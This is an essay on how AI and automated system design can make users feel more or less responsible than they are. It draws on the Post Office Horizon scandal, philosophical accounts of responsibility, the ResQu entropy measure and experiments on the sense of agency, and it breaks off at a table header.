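# How the design of AI and other technical systems can give users a mistaken sense of responsibility

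## What does it mean to have an incorrect sense of responsibility?

A sense of responsibility is a person's feeling or belief that they are answerable for an outcome or a task. People feel responsible for promises, children and jobs, and also for what they do with machines. A pilot may feel responsible for a landing, a doctor for a diagnosis that software suggested, and a shopkeeper for the figures on a till. The design of a machine can make the same person feel more or less responsible for the same event. For example, the machine may require a signature, sound an alarm too late for the person to act, or make the choice itself and display only the result.

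A person's sense of responsibility is incorrect when it does not match the responsibility they actually have, called their warranted responsibility. They might feel guilty about a fault they could neither see nor fix, or feel nothing about a harm they could easily have stopped. Philosophers disagree about some of what determines warranted responsibility, but they agree on enough to judge most ordinary cases.

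### Being responsible, being held responsible, feeling responsible

A person can be held responsible for something without being or feeling responsible for it, as a British scandal shows. The Post Office ran its branch accounts on Horizon, an IT system from the company Fujitsu, and faults in Horizon made money appear to be missing. Hundreds of postmasters, managers and assistants were wrongly accused of theft and fraud, according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025), the official summary of the public inquiry's first findings. The inquiry's *Case Illustrations* includes Harjinder Butoy, who had a branch in Nottinghamshire. In 2008 a court convicted him on ten counts of theft and sentenced him to 39 months in prison. He recalls turning down a plea bargain because he believed he had done nothing wrong. The Court of Appeal quashed all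 his convictions in 2021.

A person can be responsible without being blamed or feeling responsible. For example, an engineer might sign off a safety test that nobody ran, and a patient might later be harmed as a result. The engineer is responsible even if nobody traces the injury to the signature and the engineer never thinks about it again. People can also feel responsible when they aren't and nobody blames them. If a passenger asks a friend to stop for coffee and a lorry hits the car ten miles later, the passenger may feel responsible for years, though nobody does or should blame them.

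People can feel responsible for something even when they believe they are not. At a hearing of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2022), the evidence included the words of a Mr Skirrow, who had paid for Horizon shortfalls. He said the losses made his lifelong "guilt complex" worse, even though he "knew they were not real."

The philosopher P. F. Strawson argued in 1962 that our practices of resentment, gratitude and blame constitute moral responsibility, with no independent fact behind them. *Responsibility* (Tognazzini, 2013) explains that most philosophers now think he confused being responsible with being held responsible. The common view today is that a responsible person is an *appropriate* target of those attitudes, whether or not anyone directs them at that person. Cases like Butoy's seem to me to need that amendment to Strawson's account.

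Other people's blame is not enough to make someone responsible. If it were, Butoy would have been responsible for the missing money until the appeal judges changed their minds.

### Four kinds of responsibility

"Responsibility" has several senses, and someone can be right about their responsibility in one sense and wrong about it in another. Most writers start from a list that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart drew up in 1968. Tognazzini illustrates it with a guest who knocks over an expensive vase at a party. The guest is causally responsible because hitting the vase broke it. If the guest did it out of malice, they may also be legally responsible, so that a court may order them to pay, and morally responsible, so that the host may fairly resent what they did. Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a position, such as a parent's duty to care for a child.

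*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) makes these definitions more exact for cases involving AI. A person is causally responsible for an outcome if they were *a* cause of it, meaning a necessary element in some set of conditions that together sufficed for it. Dozens of people usually meet this definition after an accident. Legal responsibility requires more, such as a guilty act and a guilty state of mind for most crimes, or a breached duty of care that caused the damage in a negligence case. It can also fall on someone who did nothing wrong, as when an employer has to pay for an employee's negligence. If a person is morally responsible, it is reasonable to ask them for their reasons, but blaming them also requires that they fell short of some duty or standard of care. According to the paper, AI systems cannot be legally responsible, because no legal system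 counts them as legal persons, or morally responsible, because they cannot choose to act otherwise than they do and so are not moral agents.

Some of these kinds of responsibility concern a past outcome, and others concern a duty to be carried out. "The captain was responsible for the shipwreck", an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility*, means that the captain, out of the wreck's many causes, is the one who should answer for it. "The captain is responsible for the ship" describes a duty the captain had before the ship left port, whether or not it later sank. The psychologists Lagnado and Gerstenberg make the same distinction using a voter, Katie, who stays at home while a poll ends in a tie. How far her absence caused the tie is a separate question from whether she had a duty to vote.

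Someone who takes their assigned duties seriously can still have an incorrect sense of responsibility if the duties themselves are flawed. Porter and colleagues propose that a role responsibility should be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the support available, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. They give the example of expecting a human to take over an autonomous vehicle instantaneously, which is unrealistic.

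### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold that moral responsibility requires both control and knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates this with an example in which John presses a button on a wall. The button starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he did not know what he was doing and does not seem blameworthy. If someone had shoved him against the button, he would have lacked control.

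Ignorance does not always excuse a person from blame. If there was a warning sign above the button and John didn't bother to read it, most philosophers would say that his ignorance is his own fault and that he is open to blame. This matters for people who use machines, because what an operator could have known depends on what the designer put on the screen and how long the operator had to look at it.

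The control condition may not require that a person could have done otherwise, although that requirement seems natural. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* sets out Harry Frankfurt's well-known counterexample. Jones is considering some action, and Black will make him do it if he wavers. Jones goes ahead for his own reasons, so Black never intervenes. Jones had no alternative, yet he seems responsible. Critics dispute whether the example works. If it does, an operator may still be responsible for not raising an objection that a superior would have overruled.

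Machines that learn make both conditions harder to meet. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that people cannot fully predict or control a machine that keeps learning, so society must either give up such machines or accept a "responsibility gap", in which nobody is responsible for some of what they do. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) rejects both the fatalist view that this gap is new and intractable and the deflationist view that it is a false problem. It notes that bureaucracies produced gaps in blame long before machine learning. It distinguishes these from failures to explain decisions, privately or publicly, and from gaps in "active responsibility", where the people who design or use a system are not sufficiently aware of their duties or able and motivated to meet them. A user who feels no guilt is right if there really is a gap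 in blame, but when the gap is in active responsibility, the person has a duty and fails to feel it or act on it.

### An assessor with 200 claims a day

An invented example makes the possible errors easier to compare. An insurance assessor works with an AI system that reads each claim and recommends paying or refusing it. The assessor approves or rejects 200 of these recommendations a day, which leaves 2 minutes and 24 seconds per claim in an eight-hour day without breaks. Reading a whole file properly takes twelve minutes, so the assessor could read at most forty files properly, and would then have no time for the other 160 claims.

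| Person | Part in the decision | What they control | What they can find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor | Approves or rejects each recommendation | Which files to open, and the final click | The summary on the screen, and the full file if there is time |
| Developer | Trained the model and built the screen | The training data, and what the screen displays | Error rates across thousands of claims |
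| Manager | Bought the system and set the daily target | The target, the staffing, and whether the system stays in use | Test reports, complaints and appeals |
| Claimant | Files the claim and lives with the result | The accuracy of their own documents | Their own circumstances, and little about the system |

### Four ways to get it wrong

People can also feel less responsible than they are. Suppose a system recommends refusing a claim for surgery, and an assessor who has time to read the file approves the refusal in four seconds without opening it. The file contains a surgeon's letter that would have settled the matter. Afterwards it seems to the assessor that the system refused the claim, but the decision was the assessor's duty and under the assessor's control, and the assessor could easily have read the letter. Distance from the people affected, which is greater still for the system's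 developer, makes this error more likely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), people who act through a computer on strangers far away may never experience the consequences, which can weaken their sense of responsibility.

**Feeling too much responsibility.** A software update swaps two dates in the records, so a valid policy appears to have expired. The assessor reads the whole file carefully, finds nothing wrong, and approves the refusal. When the assessor later learns of the error, they feel to blame for a family's ruin. The assessor helped cause the refusal but had no way to know about the error, so blame would be unfair, though a special kind of regret might still be appropriate. The claimant can also feel wrongly responsible, for example if the refusal letter gives "incomplete information" as the reason and leads them to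 look for a mistake of their own.

A person can **feel responsible for the wrong thing**, though the strength of the feeling may be about right. The assessor might care intensely about clearing the queue by five o'clock and hardly at all about whether the refusals are sound. Less obviously, the assessor might feel answerable for all 200 outcomes while really controlling only which files to open. Porter and colleagues ask what exactly a person is responsible *for*, and they list a machine's outputs separately from human decisions, actions and omissions. On that list, the model's mistake is a machine output rather than the assessor's act, but failing to open a suspicious file is the assessor's omission.

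**The wrong person feeling it.** Suppose the model does badly on claims from people over eighty, because the training data contained few of them. The developer knew, and the manager had the test report. Neither loses any sleep, while the assessor, who was never told, feels terrible. Put crude numbers on it: warranted responsibility of 1 for the assessor and 4 each for the developer and the manager, against feelings of 9, 0 and 0. The average is 3 either way, so a survey that reported only the average for the group would find nothing wrong. (Real responsibility need not add up to a fixed total. Two people can each be fully responsible for the same harm.)

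One design can easily make one person feel too responsible and another not responsible enough, because it determines who performs the last visible act and who sees what. If the assessor's name appears on every refusal, the assessor feels that the decision was theirs. The same name lets the developer think that a human makes the decisions, and lets the manager think that the company has a safeguard. Porter and colleagues describe this pattern for blame, which falls on the clinician or operator nearest to the harm and hides the part that people further up the chain played. It is plausible to infer that feelings of responsibility follow the same pattern, since people judge their own responsibility partly by what they can see and how others treat them.

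Horizon offers some support for it. The shortfalls appeared in the accounts of individual branches, and postmasters repeatedly complained that the helpdesk made them feel they were the only ones with a problem. One of them, Martin Griffiths, became so depressed that he would not respond when his sister told him about others with unexplained shortfalls. The Independent's *First Post Office inquiry report stops short of attributing blame* reports that Post Office bosses "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate", although in the inquiry's view they should have known that Horizon was faulty. The helpdesk and the prosecutors did much of this damage, so the software's design does not fully explain it. It is also not settled which individuals were at fault. When Rowe described the investigation in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*, police were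 still preparing files on 15 suspects and the inquiry's final report was yet to come.

When two people err in opposite directions, a remedy aimed at one may not help the other, or may create a new error. If the insurer takes the assessor's name off the refusals, the assessor may stop feeling guilty about corrupted records but may also stop opening files. The developer and the manager would feel the same as before.

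## By what standard can a user's sense of responsibility be judged?

Judging whether a person's sense of responsibility is correct requires a standard for how responsible they actually are. A thermometer can confirm a fever, but no instrument measures how responsible a person is for a refused insurance claim. Engineers have proposed a rule about control and a numerical measure of human influence, and philosophers have proposed several moral accounts. These standards often give different answers about the same person.

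Whatever the standard, an investigator has to find out separately how responsible the user felt. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on civilian harms caused by military teams that use AI, proposes interview questions for this. Operators describe how capable they were of making a decision and, separately, when they felt responsible and what affected that feeling. If an operator reports feeling very responsible but having little capability, the two don't match, but the investigator still needs a standard to judge whether the feeling is mistaken.

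### No more responsibility than authority, no more authority than ability

Frank Flemisch, a researcher on human–machine systems, and his colleagues proposed a rule for dividing work between people and machines. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, extend it to AI. Under the rule, a person's responsibility should not exceed their authority, and their authority should not exceed their ability:

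$$\text{responsibility} \le \text{authority} \le \text{ability}$$

Authority is the control that the system and the organisation allow a person to exercise. Ability is the skill to perceive what is happening, choose an action and carry it out, plus resources such as tools and time. For example, a manager who has the final say over whom to hire but merely signs off an AI system's recommendations has authority without the ability to use it well.

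The insurance assessor has authority over all 200 recommendations a day, but can read only forty files properly. Authority therefore exceeds ability by 160 files, and if the insurer holds the assessor responsible for the soundness of every decision, so does responsibility. What the rule leaves the assessor to answer for is about forty careful readings, and a sensible choice of which forty. An assessor who feels answerable for every refusal in the queue feels too much. (One who opens ten files and then goes home early can't appeal to the rule, because the time was there.)

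*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) applies the same principle to AI systems that write software. It treats authority, access to information, tools and time as separate requirements. The assessor has the authority to reject a recommendation, access to the file and a button to click, and lacks only time. An insurer that checked only permissions would conclude that the assessor was in full control. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) notes that formal authority can differ from actual influence, and that a human checkpoint can become a formality.

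However, the rule has a large gap, because it sets upper limits on responsibility but no lower ones. The assessor who approved the refusal of surgery in four seconds and felt no responsibility does not break it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add that whoever exerts more control should carry more responsibility. This would rank the assessor, the developer and the manager by responsibility, but it would not settle how responsible any of them should feel.

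The time at which ability is measured also matters. *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024) discusses a drunk driver who, at the moment of the crash, can neither perceive the road properly nor avoid the accident. The driver is still blameworthy because they chose to drink knowing they would need to drive. If the rule considered only ability at the time of the harm, it would excuse the driver. The rule therefore has to cover earlier choices too, including those of the insurance manager, who never sees an individual claim but set the target that took away the assessor's time.

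Following the rule may also reduce performance. *Exploring Capability-Based Control Distributions of Human-Robot Teams Through Capability Deltas* (2024) cites evidence that human–AI teams do better when the AI decides who controls what, and notes that this is hard to reconcile with Flemisch's theory. For instance, the insurer's system might catch more errors if it chose the forty files for the assessor to open, but the assessor would no longer make that choice and should therefore feel responsible for less.

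### Measuring a person's share with information theory

The rule can't measure how far someone's responsibility exceeds their ability, because files, permissions and duties have no common unit. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) quantifies a person's causal responsibility as the part of the outcome that nobody could predict from the machine alone.

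It relies on entropy, a measure of how uncertain a result is before anyone knows it. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. A coin that always lands heads has an entropy of zero, and a coin that lands heads 95 times in 100 has an entropy of 0.29 bits, because "heads" is nearly always a correct guess. The conditional entropy $H(Z \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty about $Z$ that remains for someone who already knows $Y$. Douer and Meyer define the human's responsibility for an action $Z$ as

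$$Resp(Z) = \frac{H(Z \mid Y_1 \ldots Y_m, Y_a, Y_s)}{H(Z)}$$

Here $Y_1 \ldots Y_m$ are the machine's measurements, $Y_a$ is its analysis of them and $Y_s$ is the action it selects. The denominator is the total uncertainty about which action will be taken. The numerator is the uncertainty that remains once the machine's variables are known, which Douer and Meyer attribute to the human. The score is 0 if the machine's variables determine the action taken, and 1 if the action is statistically independent of them.

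When the machine only makes a recommendation $Y$ and the human makes the final choice $X$, the formula becomes

$$Resp = \frac{H(X \mid Y)}{H(X)} = \frac{H(X,Y) - H(Y)}{H(X)}$$

where $H(X,Y)$ is the uncertainty about the two together.

Suppose the insurer's system recommends paying half the claims and refusing half, and the assessor agrees equally often with both kinds of recommendation. The assessor then also pays half and refuses half, so $H(X)$ is one bit. If the assessor agrees 95% of the time, the uncertainty that remains after seeing the recommendation is

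$$-0.95 \log_2 0.95 - 0.05 \log_2 0.05 = 0.070 + 0.216 = 0.286 \text{ bits}$$

and the assessor's score is 0.286 divided by 1, or about 29%. The same calculation for other rates of agreement gives:

| Agreement with the system | Recommendations overruled, out of 200 | Assessor's score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100% |
| 95% | 10 | 29% |
| 99% | 2 | 8% |
| 100% | 0 | 0% |
| 0% | 200 | 0% |

An assessor who overrules 5% of recommendations scores 29%, so the score is not the percentage of claims on which the assessor changed the result. In the last row, an assessor who always does the opposite of what the system recommends scores zero, even though they change every result, because anyone who knew the recommendation could predict the decision.

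Random disagreement counts as high responsibility. An assessor who tosses a coin for every claim will agree with the system about half the time, but scores 100% because the tosses have no connection with the recommendations. Something similar happens at 95% agreement. An assessor who opens suspicious files and overrules ten bad recommendations scores about 29%, and so does one who rolls a twenty-sided die for each claim and overrules the system whenever it lands on one.

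The score is defensible as a measure of causal influence, since the claimants' fates depend on the die and the assessor decided to roll it. But it can't be a measure of judgement. Douer and Meyer suggest using it to estimate how meaningful a person's involvement is, on the premise that meaningful control requires some causal responsibility. That premise makes a score above zero necessary for meaningful control, but not sufficient. In their worked example, an autonomous weapon with a human operator, they rule out decisions made by dice by assuming that the operator is rational and knows how good the machine is. An insurer would have to check whether its assessors meet those assumptions.

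The opposite error seems more worrying to me. An assessor might cover up the recommendation, read the whole file and decide alone. If both the assessor and the system are always right, their decisions match and the score is zero, even though the assessor's own reasoning produced every decision. The formula measures whether the two sets of decisions correlate, not how the person reached them. An auditor who saw a score of 8% could not tell a careless assessor from a careful one who had found little to correct.

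The model shows that a person can have the final decision and still contribute little to the outcome. If the human and the machine have the same priorities, the human's share depends mostly on which of them is better at telling the cases apart. Douer and Meyer calculate that when the machine's sensitivity, a standard measure of this skill, is more than twice the human's, the human's share falls below 20%, even though the human can override every recommendation. They also find that an operator can have the same share whether a weapon fires only if the operator approves or fires unless the operator objects. An extra confirmation button may therefore change how responsible the operator feels without changing how much the operator contributes.

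The whole model, including that last result, ignores time, which is the assessor's main problem. The score is also an average over many decisions, so it does not apply directly to one family's refusal. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, later added three measures for past events, two of which concern a single interaction. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) instead compares an action with an alternative and takes into account what each party knew.

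### Whether feelings follow the measure

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) tested whether people's sense of their own contribution matches the score. They compared the share a perfectly rational user would have (theoretical), the share computed from participants' actions (measured), and participants' own ratings of their share (subjective).

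In the first experiment, 60 students acted as factory inspectors. In each trial, they saw a rectangle representing an item and judged whether it was intact or defective. Defective items tended to be longer. A red or green light showed an automated system's classification of the item. Students gained one point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item and lost two for accepting a defective one. Half the students had an easy task and half had a hard one, in which the two kinds of item overlapped more in length. Everyone did 100 trials with a weak system, which was right 69% of the time, and 100 with a strong one, which was right 87% of the time.

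In the second experiment, 30 other students did the hard task with two strong systems. One weighed misses against false alarms the same way the students' payoffs did. The other was overcautious and flagged almost every defective item, but also 65% of the intact ones.

| Experiment | Task | System | Theoretical share | Measured share | Own rating (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Hard | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
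| First | Hard | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| First | Easy | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| First | Easy | Strong | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Second | Hard | Strong, same priorities | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Second | Hard | Strong, overcautious | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

Across these six averages, the theoretical and measured shares correlated at 0.98, and the measured shares and the ratings at 0.94. Douer and Meyer conclude that participants judged their contribution quite accurately. I think the correlation supports only the weaker conclusion that ratings rise and fall with influence. It would be just as high if everyone felt twice as responsible as they were, and no point on a seven-point scale corresponds to a share such as 46%. The questions were also about contribution, such as whether students had relied more on the system than on their own abilities, and not about guilt or having to answer to anyone.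 And the students learned after every trial whether they had been right, which an insurance assessor may never learn.

The discrepancy was largest among students who had the hard task and a strong system that shared their priorities. A rational user in their position would have had a 12% share of responsibility, but they took 46% in one experiment and 43% in the other because they overestimated their own ability. They would have done better by ignoring the rectangle and copying the light, so a higher share of responsibility is not always an improvement. This makes it hard to say whether such a student should feel 12% or 46% responsible. The 12% figure describes what the student should have done, but 46% seems right for judging what the student did, since the student's own choices caused the extra mistakes.

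In both of Douer and Meyer's experiments, the students' ratings depended more on how good they thought the system was than on their own measured contribution. If this holds outside the laboratory, a system that merely looks impressive could make its users feel less responsible without changing their actual influence.

### An operator with a share of zero

Other people may assign an operator a very different level of responsibility from the one calculated with the model. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) examines a cheese factory in Israel with 30 milk tanks. When a sensor signals that a tank is empty, the control-room operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, a faulty sensor wrongly indicates that a tank is empty, and the flush ruins the milk still inside.

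Each tank runs empty 4.8 times a day, so an alert is correct 99.975% of the time. The operator's memory of which tanks are full is right about 90% of the time. Even when the operator thinks the tank still holds milk, the alert has a 99.775% chance of being correct. A wrong flush costs 5,040 shekels on average, while climbing up to look delays production by 15 minutes and costs 750. When the operator doubts the alert, the expected cost of flushing anyway is about 11 shekels (0.00225 × 5,040), compared with about 748 for a needless inspection. The rational policy is therefore always to obey the alert. Under that policy, the alert completely determines the action, so the operator's score is zero.

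The researchers described three incidents to five employees, each in a different role. In the first, an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined 2,000 litres of milk. The control-room operator among the five thought the person in the story had little responsibility, but the shift supervisor, quality manager, chief financial officer and production worker held that person fully or almost fully responsible. In the second incident, the loss was smaller and the alert more plausible, and the supervisor, quality manager and financial officer assigned only partial responsibility. In the third, the operator doubted an alert, went to check and found the tank empty. The supervisor, financial officer and production worker still held the operator responsible for the delay.

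The researchers call these answers anecdotal, and five people are too few to establish a general tendency. The managers' complaint also had some basis, because in the first incident the supervisor had filled that tank half an hour earlier and the operator could have called to ask. The researchers' calculation leaves out this option. But calling before every flush would save only about 1.3 shekels of expected loss each time (0.00025 × 5,040), and the factory had some 144 alerts a day. The operator had no sign that this was the alert to ask about, so the complaint seems to rely on hindsight.

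A score of zero means that any operator following the best policy would also have pressed the button. Pressing it was still a cause of the loss, in the sense that Porter and colleagues use. The operator is therefore right to think "I flushed that tank" but probably wrong to think "a better operator would have saved the milk."

### Nobody responsible, or many people?

A person's causal share in a decision does not determine their moral responsibility for it. Suppose an assessor who always agrees with the system notices that one refusal is obviously wrong but approves it anyway to finish early. The assessor's causal share is zero, yet the assessor is plainly to blame. Someone who overrules the system after carefully reading a file that turns out to contain forged documents can have a large causal share without being to blame.

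Responsibility is harder to judge when nobody did anything wrong. Some philosophers think AI creates responsibility gaps in such cases. Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that they instead involve an abundance of responsibility, with many people responsible for the same harm.

He uses "responsible" to mean answerable. Others can reasonably ask an answerable person to explain and justify what they did, and the people they harmed may have a right to an answer. On his account, a person is answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that type of harm, even if they were not at fault.

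Kiener's main example, borrowed from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. The driver would further wrong the family by calling it bad luck and saying it had nothing to do with them. Kiener explains this with the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason someone fails to act on becomes a reason to do the next best thing. A parent who fails to take the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. The driver can no longer protect the child, so the next best thing includes telling the parents what happened and acknowledging a part in it. Kiener presents this as the best explanation of such cases, not as a conclusive argument. The philosopher David Shoemaker denies that the driver is answerable, because the accident does not reflect the driver's judgement.

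With AI, many people may be in the driver's position. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol designs software that speeds a car up when the road is clear, but the software sometimes mistakes a gap in the fog for clear conditions. Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. The car crashes, and it would not have crashed without both the software's error and the tyres. According to Kiener, Carol and Dan are each answerable for the whole crash, because a person's responsibility does not shrink when more people are involved. Contributing less may weaken the obligation to answer but does not remove it. Someone whose faulty backup system never came into operation is not answerable, because that system did not help cause the crash.

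Kiener assumes that everyone involved in developing and using an AI system has a general obligation to guard against its normal risks. Under the obligation condition, a technician who installed the servers is not answerable if they have no such obligation, however clear the causal chain. The abundance of responsibility therefore depends on how many people have this obligation.

Defenders of responsibility gaps can also reply that people can be answerable without deserving blame, and that blame is what is missing. Kiener responds that there is a gap only if the missing responsibility is needed. He argues that if people had a fair practice of answering to one another, they would not need blame as well, unless the answers revealed a fault. I don't think this refutes the idea of a gap in blame, because a dozen people may be answerable for a crash for which nobody is blameworthy. Kiener himself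 also stresses that when many people are answerable, questioning them all is impractical and singling out a few is unjust.

*An Axiomatic Approach to Formalized Responsibility Ascription* (2021) turns intuitions like these into formal conditions and proves impossibility results about them. One condition is that there are no voids, meaning outcomes for which nobody is responsible. Another is that everyone must be able to act in a way that avoids responsibility. Kiener's account fills many voids but makes the second condition harder to satisfy, since his lorry driver could have been sure of avoiding answerability only by not driving.

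### The same feeling under different standards

Suppose the model that does badly on claims from people over 80 leads the insurer to refuse a valid claim from an 84-year-old woman. The assessor, who agrees with the system 99% of the time, used the day's reading time sensibly and saw nothing odd in the summary. The developer knew of the weakness and could have fixed it. The assessor feels strongly responsible, while the developer feels no responsibility.

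| Standard | The assessor's strong feeling | The developer's lack of feeling |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability | Too much, as there was no time to read the file | No verdict, as the rule sets only upper limits |
| ResQu score | Too much, as the share is 8% | No verdict, as the formula covers only the user and the machine |
| Blameworthiness | Too much, as the assessor could not reasonably have known | Too little, as the developer knew and could have acted |
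| Kiener's answerability | Correct, as the assessor contributed and had a duty to guard against wrong refusals | Too little, for the same reasons |

The ResQu score leaves 92% of the responsibility to "the automation". That share includes everything the developer and the manager decided, but the score assigns none of it to a person. An insurer that used only the two engineering standards could therefore learn that its assessors felt too guilty without learning that its developers did not feel guilty enough.

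Much of the disagreement about the assessor disappears once it is clear what the assessor feels. The belief "I deserve to be punished for this" is false, and "My judgement decided this case" is mostly false. "Her family can ask me what I did, and I should tell them" is true if Kiener is right. A person may describe any of these beliefs as feeling responsible, so an investigator who asks only how responsible someone feels can't tell which standard to apply.

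## Which design features make users feel less responsible than they are?

A design feature makes users feel less responsible than they are if it reduces their sense of responsibility more than it reduces their actual responsibility. Many features reduce both. If the insurer no longer let the assessor reject recommendations, the assessor would feel less responsible for refusals and would be right. If the insurer only replaced claimants' names with reference numbers, the assessor would keep the same powers, files and time, so feeling less responsible would be a mistake. Most experiments measure only the feeling, or behaviour that may depend on it, so they usually don't show whether participants' actual responsibility also changed.

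### Distance, cheerful screens and authority

*Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) introduced the term "moral buffer" for the psychological distance that an interface can put between people and the effects of their actions. The idea is related to moral disengagement, the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for the ways people switch off self-criticism so that they can do something wrong. A moral buffer, such as a screen or an automated recommendation, makes this easier.

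Cummings was mainly concerned with weapons that an operator can redirect in flight from more than 1,000 miles away. She drew on Stanley Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s, in which an experimenter ordered participants to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. By her account, 70% refused when they could see the victim, but only 35% when the victim was somewhere else and out of contact. (The 70% comes from a version in which participants also had to hold the victim's hand on the shock plate, so sight was not the only difference.)

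An interface's tone may also distance users from the consequences of their actions. Cummings describes a military planning tool whose help feature was a happy, cute dog. She argues that the dog could detach planners from the deaths they are planning, and that making the task more fun is the wrong way to relieve their stress. She did not test the dog's effect on anyone.

Her medical example is APACHE, a hospital system that estimates when further treatment of a patient would be futile. Its designers meant doctors only to consult it. But because its recommendations have consistently been accurate, overworked staff may come to treat it as an authority, follow it by default, and feel that the computer turned off the life support. The doctors can still examine the patient and overrule the system, so they remain responsible for the decision.

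In another of Cummings's cases, however, operators who felt little responsibility might have been right. During the Iraq war, the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. Its operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, their displays were confusing and often wrong, and they lacked training. The design had taken away much of their ability to prevent the deaths.

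The psychologist Abraham Rutchick ran what CSUN's *It Is Psychologically Easier to Kill from a Distance* (2017) calls one of the first experiments on whether distance makes killing easier. Participants operated a fake machine that they believed killed ladybirds. Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier* reports that people in the same room as the insects tried to kill fewer than people who operated the machine remotely. Remote participants who thought the machine was in another state did not try to kill significantly more than those who thought it was in another room. If the same is true of weapons, controlling one through a screen next door to the target might weaken restraint about as much as controlling it from another continent.

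A video filter can have a similar effect. Nautilus' *How We're Becoming Bigger Jerks Online* describes three experiments with the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide money with another. People divided it more selfishly when the interface blurred their partner's face. This is a cleaner test of a moral buffer than the Patriot case because blurring a face doesn't reduce the player's control over the money.

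These experiments measured what people did, and the participants may not have felt any less responsible. Someone might kill more insects remotely because doing so is less disgusting, or keep more money because a blurred face arouses less sympathy, and still feel just as responsible.

The evidence about authority has the same limitation. In one experiment that Cummings cites, 39 of 40 people made errors by following incorrect automated directives that they could have checked against other information. This tendency to follow automated cues without checking them is called automation bias. *Robots in the moral loop* cites research in which people obeyed robots in positions of authority about as much as they obeyed human authorities. Both results show that machines can influence people, but they don't show that people feel less responsible as a result, because someone can obey a machine and still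 feel guilty about it.

### How to measure a sense of agency

Psychologists have studied a closely related feeling, the sense of agency, which is the experience of causing an event. It has two parts. The *feeling* of agency is immediate and often unconscious, like the background awareness that you are the one turning on a light. The *judgement* of agency is your conclusion, when you think about the event afterwards, about whether you caused it.

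To measure the judgement, researchers simply ask people to rate how far they caused something or were in control of it. The feeling is harder to measure, because asking about it makes people reflect. Researchers usually rely instead on intentional binding, an effect that Patrick Haggard and colleagues reported in 2002. When people deliberately do something that has a clear result, the action and its result seem closer together in time than they were. When the movement is involuntary, the two seem further apart.

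In one version of the test, a person presses a key, hears a tone and estimates the time between them. If the real interval is 500 milliseconds and the person says 440, the error is −60 milliseconds. Researchers take a consistently negative error as a sign that people felt they caused the tone.

Neither measure captures responsibility. A guest who knocks over a vase by accident can have a strong sense of agency and still deserve no blame. A person can also be responsible for an omission, such as not opening a file, where there is no action whose link to the outcome could be measured. But people who don't feel that they caused a harm may be slower to ask whether they are responsible for it.

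*Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) summarises a 2012 study by Coyle and others that varied how much a computer helped people with a task. A little help left their sense of agency intact, but a lot reduced it, even when it got them what they wanted. Bruno Berberian and colleagues found something similar with automated air traffic control. Voice commands can also weaken the sense of agency, while tapping one's own skin instead of a button can strengthen it.

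The more a computer does, the less the user does, so the weaker sense of agency found in studies of assistance may be accurate. Those findings therefore don't show that users were mistaken. A better test would have the computer act while the user still determined exactly what happened.

### Giving a command and watching the computer carry it out

Didion and colleagues ran two online experiments of this kind, adapting a study by Roland Pfister and others in which one person's key press signalled another person to press a key. In that study, leaders showed binding for the follower's action, but neither leaders nor followers showed it for the final outcome. Didion and colleagues replaced the follower with a computer.

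Their first experiment had 36 participants, one of whom they excluded. In each round, the participant pressed a key, which caused a beep. The computer then said "up", "down", "left" or "right" in a synthetic voice, and a square moved in that direction. In half of the 120 rounds, participants pressed an arrow key and the computer repeated their choice. In the other half, they pressed the spacebar and the computer picked a direction at random. After each round, participants estimated the length of one of three intervals, each of which lasted 200 to 700 milliseconds.

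Participants experienced the interval between their key press and the beep as shorter than it was. They did not significantly overestimate or underestimate the interval between the beep and the voice. They experienced the interval between the voice and the square's movement as longer than it was, which is the opposite of binding. Whether they had chosen the direction made no significant difference.

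Didion and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in this experiment. The computer responded to the beep rather than directly to the participant, and participants had no reason to care where the square went. In the second experiment, they removed the beep and turned the task into a game in which a ghost moved left or right and won or lost ten points. Participants again either chose the direction with an arrow key or pressed the spacebar to leave it to chance. The computer announced the direction, and the ghost moved. Fifty people took part, and the analysis included 47 of them.

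Participants who could choose went for the points 99% of the time, so they evidently understood the game and wanted to win. This time they also rated, from 0 to 4, how much they had caused the ghost's movement.

| Measure | Participant chose the direction | Computer chose at random |
|---|---|---|
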